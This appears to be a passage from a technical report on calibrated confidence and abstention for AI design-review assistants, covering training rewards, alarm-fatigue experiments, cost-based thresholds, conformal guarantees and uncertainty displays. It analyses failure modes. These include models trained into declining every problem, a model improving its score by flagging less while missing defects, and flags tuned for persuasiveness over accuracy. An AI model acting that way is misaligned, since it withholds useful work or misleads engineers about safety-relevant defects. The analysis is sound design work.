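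Training directly on a reward for declining can produce a model that always declines or never does. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for success, *c* for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. Subtracting *c* from each reward and dividing by 1 − *c* turns these into 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*), which is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with *t* = *c*. In a maze-solving task, standard training produced a model that always took the fallback when *c* was 0.3 or more, and one that stopped using it when *c* was 0.1. A small language model trained on mathematics with *c* at 0.4 also ended up declining every training problem.

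The likely reason is that an untrained model fails often, so declining really does pay better at first. Once the model declines nearly every time, it makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximise, for each problem,

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of avoiding an error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. This also makes the threshold less sharp. If the model's chance of solving a problem is fixed at some *p* below *c*, the formula's value is highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. At *c* = 0.8, the model would still attempt a nearly hopeless problem about 20% of the time.

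They trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics and varied *c* through an instruction added to each problem, which ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the larger model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of responses and its successes by 3.1 percentage points. Its successes were initially at most 20.9%, so at the most cautious setting it solved at most 17.8% and declined at least 73.3%. At most two thirds of the answers it gave were right, although *c* was 0.8. The model does not state its confidence, so there is no calibration error to compare, but the results show a better trade-off between successes and errors than the same models achieved with the calibration reward and a threshold.

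The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions in history, medicine and geography, the model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall). A single model with adjustable caution could suit design review, where an engineer might want more guesses at the concept stage than just before construction.

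### A building code model that never learns to decline

*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, by Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), applies reinforcement learning to engineering rules but does not train confidence. Their system turns clauses from Singapore's building regulations into outlines of checking programs, which programmers then complete. The researchers trained a version of the open model Mistral 7B on 664 pairs of clauses and outlines, and tested it on 68. The pairs came from a real project in which people had written and tested the programs.

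The reward measures how much the generated outline overlaps with the reference. If the reference contains components A, B and C and the model produces A, B and D, two of the four distinct components match, so the reward is 0.5. The researchers subtract 1 for invalid code and 3 for an output that is much too short. For the supervised version that gained most, this training cut the number of edits needed to correct an outline's structure by 21.3%. Across all versions, it reduced the average number of invented components per outline from 21.6 to 18.6.

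Under these rules, a model that replied that a clause was too ambiguous to translate would usually get −4, the lowest possible reward. The researchers added the length penalty because, without the two penalties, the model eventually produced empty functions and invalid code. A system that should be able to decline therefore needs a separate, recognisable output for doing so, with its own reward.

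The overlap reward can also mark good work as wrong. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on a related task in which experts' choices differed from one another by about 0.63, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is no overlap. Their model differed from the references by 0.71. Confidence trained on this measure would partly predict whether the model had chosen the same names as the original programmers. The researchers suggest running the finished code on test buildings instead, which would give a clearer right-or-wrong result to predict.

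### Where design review labels come from

A firm that wants to train an assistant on its own work has three obvious sources of labels. Closed review comments record what a reviewer questioned and how the designer responded. Change orders, which amend a construction contract after signing, can reveal defects that review missed, but many result from a client's new wishes or unexpected ground conditions. The firm can also plant defects in a design so that it knows the correct answers, but these defects may not resemble real ones.

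An engineer may accept a wrong flag because they trust the assistant too much, or because making a harmless change is quicker than arguing, so acceptance doesn't prove there was a defect. Suppose engineers accept 90% of right flags and 20% of wrong ones. They will then accept 27% of flags that have a 10% chance of being right, and 83% of flags that have a 90% chance. A model trained perfectly on acceptance would learn to state 27% and 83% instead of 10% and 90%. Tan, Lin and colleagues likewise warn that errors in marking can carry over into a model's confidence. Rewarding acceptance might also teach the model to write more persuasive flags rather than more accurate ones. For training, a firm should record separately whether the engineer accepted the flag, whether the design changed, and whether a second engineer confirmed the defect.

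The log also leaves out defects that nobody flagged. In the 400-item example, the assistant raised 30 flags, of which 12 were right, and missed 8 defects. With *t* at 0.75, the flags score 12 − 18 × 3 = −42, while declining to judge any of those 30 items scores 0. The 8 missed defects do not lower either score because they are not in the log. A model trained only on this log could therefore improve its score by flagging less, even if it missed more defects.

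Training needs packages in which engineers also know the status of unflagged items, from planted defects, audits and defects found later. The reward should cover every item, but a single confidence threshold won't work for both flags and clearances. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so a model that declared all 400 items sound and was right about 95% of them would score 380 − 20 × 3 = 320. If clearing an item required 98% confidence, each missed defect would lose 49 points, and the same model would score 380 − 20 × 49 = −600. The right thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

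The firm should also reserve whole projects for later tests and keep them out of training. Shi and colleagues removed duplicate pairs, but some of their test examples still shared regulation text or reference outlines with training examples, so their results are weak evidence of how a model would perform on unfamiliar regulations.

### Training on ambiguous requirements

When a requirement has two reasonable readings, a single right-or-wrong label teaches the model to give one and leave out the other. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness.

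On a medical task where several diagnoses could fit the symptoms, the model gave three diagnoses in one response. It scored 0.77 for covering the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained with the ordinary calibration reward, and its output was less than half as long. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On text questions with missing information, coverage rose from 0.22 to 0.27 and the accuracy of the first answer from 17% to 19%. The method therefore seems better suited to questions with several plausible answers than to every check on a drawing.

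A firm could have several engineers interpret each ambiguous clause independently and keep all their answers. If three of five read a clause as requiring a second valve, calibration training on those labels would lead the model towards 60% confidence in that reading. That percentage predicts how engineers would read the clause, not how likely the design is to fail, so the label should record which of the two it measures.

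Other questions have an answer that isn't in the supplied documents. A firm can create training examples by removing the sheet or clause that contains the answer, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave open whether a model should then reply "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. The first reply is more useful to an engineer, especially if the model also names the missing document, because a guess at 5% confidence doesn't indicate that the answer is on another sheet.

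## Choosing what to flag, what to clear and what to hand back

Once an assistant has a confidence for each possible defect, it can flag the item, clear it, or abstain and hand it back. Clearing an item tells the engineer that it needs no further check, while handing it back leaves the engineer to check it unaided. The firm has to set the confidence cut-offs for these actions, and the best ones depend on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are and how much checking engineers will really do.

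### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose an engineer needs 0.25 hours to check a flag, and missing a serious defect causes 20 hours of extra work later. If a flag has probability *p* of being right, checking it avoids 20*p* hours of later work on average. Checking saves time overall when 20*p* is more than 0.25, or when *p* is above 1.25%. For a minor fault that would cause only 0.5 hours of extra work, *p* has to be above 50%. In both cases, the threshold is the time a check takes divided by the extra time a miss would add.

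This assumes that engineers recognise every real defect when they check a flag. If they recognise only half, the threshold for serious defects doubles to 2.5%, and flagging minor faults is never worthwhile.

Commercial code review tools use much higher thresholds. Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin has several AI agents examine a proposed code change and scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence. By default, it posts only findings that score 80 or more, though users can change this threshold. If the score were a calibrated probability, 80% would be the right threshold for faults that waste 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31 hours (about 19 minutes) if missed. At that setting, the plugin would hide a flag with a 70% chance of pointing to a 20-hour defect, although checking it would save 14 hours on average.

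Anthropic sells a separate managed service under the same name. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect, even though it comments on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and raises an average of 7.5 issues on them. This suggests that engineers rarely object to the findings, but they can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher. The figure also doesn't measure missed bugs.

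### Why a shorter list can catch more

In the 400-item example, the assistant raises 30 flags and 12 are right. Suppose all the defects are serious and a lower threshold would produce 200 flags, 18 of them right. Checking the 30 flags takes 7.5 hours and saves 240 hours, a net gain of 232.5 hours. Checking the 200 flags takes 50 hours and saves 360 hours, a net gain of 310 hours. The cost rule therefore favours the longer list, even though only 9% of its flags are right.

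But the engineer has to check all 200 flags to get that gain. If engineers tire of wrong flags and dismiss more than a quarter of the long list unread, it becomes the worse choice, because 0.75 × 310 = 232.5. An engineer with only 7.5 hours can check 30 flags, and 30 chosen at random from the long list would contain about 3 real defects instead of 12.

### How people respond to false alarms

The best evidence on whether people dismiss flags comes from simulated control rooms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, who did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of a chemical product. The share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. Participants knew this share and lost money for wrong decisions.

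In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of alarms. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Without a way to check, ignoring alarms was a sensible way to maximise correct decisions, but it meant ignoring real faults.

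In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and this nearly eliminated the problem. Even when only 10% of alarms were right, most people checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. When 70% of alarms were right, only 82% of decisions were correct, probably because people more often acted on an alarm without checking it. High precision can therefore encourage engineers to accept wrong flags.

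Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference, but adding another task did. With this heavier workload, participants ignored most alarms when only 10% were right, but checking was still the most common response when 30% or 50% were right. On this evidence, engineers might keep checking flags at the short list's 40% precision but not at the long list's 9%. The comparison is loose, because the participants' checks took seconds and a design check may take 15 minutes.

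False alarms can also make an aid worse than no aid. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. Another group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers used a score called d′, where higher is better, to measure how well students told failures from normal operation.

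| Aid | Detection score (d′) | Seconds to respond when the aid correctly raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (on the corresponding trials) |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still responded to 93% of true alarms, but more slowly, and they also accepted 35% of the false ones. They did significantly worse than students with no aid, while students whose aid was prone to misses did not. However, Dixon and colleagues had told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. Engineers seldom learn what an assistant missed, so the experiment does not show that misses do less harm than false alarms in design review.

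### Graded alarms

An assistant could report more possible defects without presenting them all as equally likely. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* with 44 students in a similar simulated plant, who could not check the alerts. Every system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of them were right. One system had a single kind of alarm, and the others graded alerts by likelihood.

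| System | Kind of alert | Share right | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Grading the alerts reduced needless repairs but not missed faults. Students with three grades treated yellow alerts almost as if nothing was wrong, although about six of the 34 were real. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come from students in effect applying a stricter threshold. They cite earlier evidence that a stricter single threshold can make people respond to more alarms without increasing total misses.

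An 18% chance of a serious defect is more than 14 times the 1.25% threshold. If an assistant grades flags only by likelihood, engineers may ignore the flags for the most serious defects.

### What Google learned from code warnings

Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how Google came to limit the warnings these tools show. In May 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of those, but fixed only 16%. Many warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix. Google later posted FindBugs warnings as comments in code reviews, but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

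Google now judges warnings by what developers do with them. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action on it, even if the warning is correct. A check that appears during code review must keep its effective false positives below 10%. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and if the ratio of these clicks to requests for a fix exceeds 10%, Google disables the analyser until its author improves it. In January 2018, the tools received about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 requests for a fix a day.

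A developer's click against a warning doesn't always mean the warning is wrong. About once a week, a developer complained about a check on the formatting of text messages, and the check was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the warning. A firm that removes checks based only on complaints could lose some that work.

The 10% limit also suits Google because the company can fix a bug in an online service relatively cheaply by releasing a corrected version. A contractor can't fix a design error that cheaply once the concrete is cast, so the same limit would hide flags that are well worth checking.

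### Ranking flags by what they could save

Ordering the flags by expected saving per hour of checking works better than using a single confidence threshold, which cannot suit both serious and minor defects. Suppose each of these flags takes 0.25 hours to check.

| Possible defect | Chance of being right | Cost if missed | Expected saving | Saving per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersized connection | 10% | 20 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
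| Valve facing the wrong way | 3% | 20 hours | 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Wrong sheet number in a note | 90% | 0.5 hours | 0.45 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Inconsistent abbreviation | 40% | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.8 hours |

An 80% threshold would show only the wrong sheet number. The engineer should instead start with the connection and work down the list until time runs out or the next flag would take longer to check than it would save. The last flag would take longer, so it isn't worth checking.

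Serious flags with a low chance of being right still need a limit, because too many wrong ones could make engineers stop checking them. The firm can start by setting the limit at the number engineers have time to check, then track how many they do check. It can set a stricter limit on minor flags. Anthropic suggests instructing its managed code reviewer to post at most five minor comments and give only a count of the rest. As in testing, the firm should keep every suppressed flag in the log.

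### When to hand an item back

Items without flags also need a decision. Chow's rule, from 1970, covers a classifier that can answer yes, answer no or decline. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as answering yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answering no if it is below *c*, and otherwise declining. If *c* is 0.2, the classifier answers only when the probability of yes or no is above 80%. It gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%, so accurate confidence matters most near the cut-offs.

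In design review, wrongly flagging an item and wrongly clearing one waste very different amounts of time. A flag points the engineer to one claimed defect, but if the assistant hands an item back without identifying a defect, the engineer has to inspect the whole item. Suppose that inspection takes 0.5 hours and a missed serious defect wastes 20 hours. Clearing an item with probability *p* of a serious defect would then lose 20*p* hours on average, so the assistant should clear it only if *p* is below 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%.

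If unaided engineers find half of the defects, handing an item back saves only 10*p* hours, and the cut-off rises to 5%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise includes the cost of human review and the reviewer's error rate when it derives such cut-offs.

Chow's rule gives the lowest cost only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. An average over many items can be especially misleading. In the 400-item example, there are 8 defects among the 370 unflagged items, a rate of 2.2%, so clearing them all looks acceptable. But if 5 of those defects are in 70 connection details and 3 are in the other 300 items, the rates are 7.1% and 1.0%, and the assistant should hand back the connections and clear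 the rest.

Clearing everything would add 8 × 20 = 160 hours of work. Handing back the connections would take 70 × 0.5 = 35 hours of checking, and the 3 remaining defects would add 60 hours, for a total of 95 hours. Even if engineers found only half of the defects in the connections, the total would be 145 hours.

Raising the confidence required for clearance may not solve the problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decline the cases it is least confident about generally improves average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. If the assistant is overconfident about connections, a stricter cut-off may hand back other items before connections. The firm therefore needs to audit each type of item separately. To show with 95% confidence that the defect rate for connections is below 2.5%, an auditor would have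 to check about 120 of them and find no defects, by the 3 / *n* rule for clean samples.

A firm can't gather this much evidence for defects that could kill people. If a miss is treated as equivalent to losing 2,000 hours, the cut-off falls to 0.025%, and the firm would need about 12,000 clean items to support it. Engineers should check such items regardless of the assistant's confidence.

Strict cut-offs matter because engineers may not look at cleared items again. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, when silence was correct 98% of the time, participants checked almost none of the containers without an alarm. When it was correct 93% of the time, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% under the heavier workload. In the 400-item example, silence is correct 97.8% of the time, which is close to the higher rate in the experiment.

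### Three statuses for items without flags

An engineer can act on silence only if it has one meaning. Every item without a flag should therefore have one of three statuses.

| Status | What happened | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | The assistant completed the check and its estimate is below the cut-off for clearing | Include the item in audit samples |
| Not checked | The assistant never opened the item, ran out of time or has no check for this kind of defect | Run the check again or do it by hand |
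| Checked but undecided | The assistant examined the item, but could not settle the matter or could not reach the confidence needed to clear it | Find the missing information and judge the item |

An item marked "checked, nothing found" can still be defective, as 3 of the 300 cleared items in the example are. The status should also name the kind of defect the assistant checked for. An assistant may have checked a connection for wrong dimensions but not for missing bolts, and "checked" alone would not show that. Software can assign "not checked" from its record of the sheets it opened and the checks it ran, without relying on the model's output.

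Anthropic's managed reviewer already separates some of these cases. If it finds nothing, it reports that it detected no issues. If a review fails or times out, it reports that in the title, and if the customer has reached a spending limit, it posts a comment that no review took place. But completed, failed and timed-out reviews all end with the same neutral result, which never blocks the code change, so a team that checks only whether the change can go ahead will miss the difference.

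### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what a firm gains by letting the assistant abstain more. Testers calculate the curve by varying the confidence cut-off and recording, at each setting, coverage (the share of items judged) and risk (the share of those judgments that are wrong), as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes. For clearances, it is more useful to count only the cleared items that turn out to be defective. In the example, the assistant always judges the 30 flagged items, and the firm chooses how many of the other 370 it clears.

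| Items cleared | Coverage of all 400 | Defects among cleared items | Risk among cleared items | Hours of unaided checking | Checking plus missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 100% | 8 | 2.2% | 0 | 160 hours |
| 300 | 82.5% | 3 | 1.0% | 35 | 95 hours |
| 200 | 57.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 85 | 105 hours |
| 0 | 7.5% | 0 | – | 185 | 185 hours |

Clearing 200 items instead of 300 lowers the risk but costs more overall. The extra 100 items the assistant hands back contain only 2 defects, a 2.0% rate, below the 2.5% cut-off. The firm should look at the defect rate in each group it is about to hand back, because the average among the cleared items doesn't show whether the next check is worthwhile.

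How much the assistant must abstain depends largely on how well its confidence ranks the items. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share of cases it must abstain on as (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*), where *μ* is the error rate without abstention and *α* is the target. With *μ* at 2.2% and *α* at 1%, the minimum is about 1.2% of the 370 items, or five when rounded up. An assistant that ranked the items perfectly could reach the target by handing back five defective items, while the one in the example has to hand back 70.

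Experiments with language models show how much the choice of confidence signal matters. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B answered science questions. At a 10% error rate, it could answer 46.3% of them when it decided which to answer by verifying its own answers, but only 0.9% when it used average token probability. On questions about common misconceptions, self-verification helped much less, and a different measure based on token probabilities did better.

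Buyers should compare assistants at the same coverage, because an assistant can appear more accurate simply by leaving more of the difficult items to engineers. A model trained to decline may offer only one combination of risk and coverage, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the competing method's cut-off until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their errors.

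### Conformal guarantees

A cut-off that worked on past projects may have done so by luck. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the cut-off that guarantees a limit on the average error rate, provided that new cases resemble past ones. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 past cases and a target of 6.5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's confidence in each past answer and whether the answer was right.
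2. Lower the confidence cut-off gradually, which lets more answers through.
3. Stop before more than 18 wrong answers pass.
4. Use that cut-off for new cases.

If a new case is equally likely to take any position among the 301 cases formed by adding it to the 300 old ones, the probability that it is wrong and still passes is at most 19 / 301, or 6.31%. Allowing 19 wrong answers through would raise the bound to 20 / 301, or 6.64%, which is above the target.

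This bound covers all cases, including those the model abstains on. If the model answers only half of them, up to 12.6% of its answers could be wrong. With *n* past cases, the bound is at least 1 / (*n* + 1), so a firm needs at least 99 past cases for a bound of 1%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past and new cases is equally likely. Because items from one drawing set are not independent, the firm should treat each project as one case and measure the share of its items that the assistant wrongly clears. A firm with 20 past projects can't guarantee a wrongly cleared share below 1/21, or 4.8%, however many items those projects contain.

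The changes that upset calibration, such as a new discipline or standard, can also break exchangeability. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested cut-offs on different datasets from the ones used to set them. The cut-offs failed to meet the target in 14 of the 16 cases where the model's error rate without abstention was above it. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for such changes and recalculating the cut-off when they become too large. Recalculating takes little compute, but in design review the firm also needs engineers to judge a new set of cases.

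Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average. In the example, clearing all 370 unflagged items meets a 2.5% target, although 7.1% of the connections are defective. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that separate guarantees are possible for large groups chosen in advance, so a firm with enough past cases could set a cut-off for connections alone. But Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that an exact guarantee for each individual connection is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

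### When abstention goes too far

An assistant that abstains on everything is useless, even though it never makes a wrong judgment. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore gives such a model a score of zero and treats its error rate as undefined. In the 400-item example, handing back all the unflagged items takes 185 hours, more than the 160 hours lost by clearing them all. Engineers with that many items to check may also start to skim and miss defects they would have found on a shorter list.

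The firm therefore has to match how often the assistant abstains to the time engineers have for checks. Some methods minimise expected cost while keeping the share of declined cases below a fixed limit. If engineers have only 20 hours for unaided checks, they can inspect 40 of the 70 connections, starting with those where a failure would cost most. The other 30 should stay on the project's open-items list until someone checks them, and the assistant should not clear them just to meet the limit.

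## Wording and displaying the uncertainty

A firm that has a calibrated figure for a flag must still decide what the engineer will see. Most experiments on this choice involved members of the public solving puzzles, answering medical questions or estimating prices, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers.

### People follow the confidence they see

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it showed high confidence in a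 wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on five it was medium.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on puzzles with matching labels, and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. They tended to accept advice labelled high and reject advice labelled low, whether or not it was right. The researchers' index of automation bias compares how often people given wrong advice abandoned a right answer with how often they kept it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice was labelled high and 0.14 when it was labelled low.

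Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, or how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. When a calibrated assistant states 60%, it is wrong four times in ten, and the engineer can't tell in advance which answers are wrong. Labels that are high for every right answer and low for every wrong one almost reveal which answers are right, so a real assistant would probably help less. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

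In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied how closely an AI's displayed confidence matched its accuracy. They asked 126 people which of three US cities a photo showed. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the confidence shown with it averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice photos and then 30 more, answering before and after seeing the advice. Another 126 people did the same task, but the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the right answers during practice.

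| Average confidence shown | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback | Noticed the mismatch, no warning | Noticed the mismatch, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points | 29% | 76% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points | – | – |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 26% | 74% |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit, and without a warning most people did not notice it. The warning helped them notice but hardly improved their accuracy. With the overconfident AI, people who were warned accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. A notice that the assistant tends to be overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for correcting its figures. The uncorrected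 figures in the 1,000-flag log were 25 to 30 points too high, compared with an error of ten points in this experiment.

### Number, category or phrase

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or nothing. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one.

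Participants trusted the answer most when it had a simple label and least when it had a percentage, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Even the level of confidence made little difference, as people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust.

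These results don't show that labels are better for design review. Participants rated an answer but didn't have to act on it, and higher trust is no advantage when the answer is wrong. Each participant also saw only one screenshot, whereas Fregosi's participants saw the label change from puzzle to puzzle, which may be why it affected them so much more. Like Fregosi's participants, an engineer working through 30 flags can compare one confidence level with another.

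Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer. An engineer who reads "85% confident" that way will check less than one who expects 15 of every 100 such flags to be wrong.

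The wording "About 6 in 10 flags like this were right" leaves less room for these misreadings because readers can see what is being counted. None of these experiments tested such wording on engineers, so this advantage is an inference.

One engineer may take "high" confidence to mean 70% and another 95%. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because earlier studies had disagreed about whether 75% was high or medium confidence, but a label only hides that disagreement. If a firm uses categories, it should give each a fixed range and show the number as well.

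Phrases are riskier still if the model chooses them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected people's ratings of the probability that each of 115 expressions conveys, averaging 336 ratings per expression. They then fitted a score to each expression based on whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used that expression.

| Phrase | Probability people attach to it | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
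|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The scores in the last column are probably not literal frequencies, because they run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", and three phrases share the same value. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the scores come from one set of questions. The order is still informative, since GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign than its "very likely", the opposite of what a human reader would assume.

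Duan and colleagues address this problem by learning a separate table for each model. A review assistant can avoid it more simply if its software converts the calibrated figure into words using a table written by the firm. The engineer should not see the model's own "likely" or "probably".

### First person or impersonal

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedging. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one of these groups, half of the AI's answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, half contained an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The hedges appeared on both right and wrong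 answers.

| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, only in how much they wanted to use the system. The results therefore do not establish that first-person hedges are better than impersonal ones at reducing agreement or raising accuracy.

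The results for individual answers also point toward impersonal hedges. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the system in general, while impersonal ones did at least as well at marking the doubtful answers. Engineers mostly need the doubtful answers marked, because a confidence on each flag is meant to show which flags are more reliable than others.

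The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). In design review, either explanation may be right, so the flag should give the actual cause. For example, "The last digit is too blurred to read" and "the two sheets disagree" are both impersonal but identify different problems.

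Hedging did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong, even people who saw a first-person hedge in its answer were correct only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who answered without the AI.

### One figure for the flag or several for its parts

A flag may combine a value the assistant read clearly, another it read with difficulty, and a rule it may have misapplied, so a confidence for each part seems more informative than one overall figure. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people in four groups of 48. Participants answered eight medical questions with the help of prewritten AI answers, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding.

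One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The relation-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The token-level group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram did not significantly affect agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

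Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. In design review, an engineer could therefore end up studying the assistant's diagram instead of the drawing. The percentages in the diagram came from the same model that wrote the answer, so they were not an independent check.

Shading some words may have raised agreement because the unshaded words looked verified, though the experiment can't confirm this. If the assistant is unsure whether a dimension reads 0.098 or 0.099, it would probably be clearer to mark the last digit on the drawing and leave the rest of the flag unshaded.

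The results may not be due to the level of detail alone. The displays also looked very different, and the shading used token probabilities while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence. Still, the experiment shows that more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

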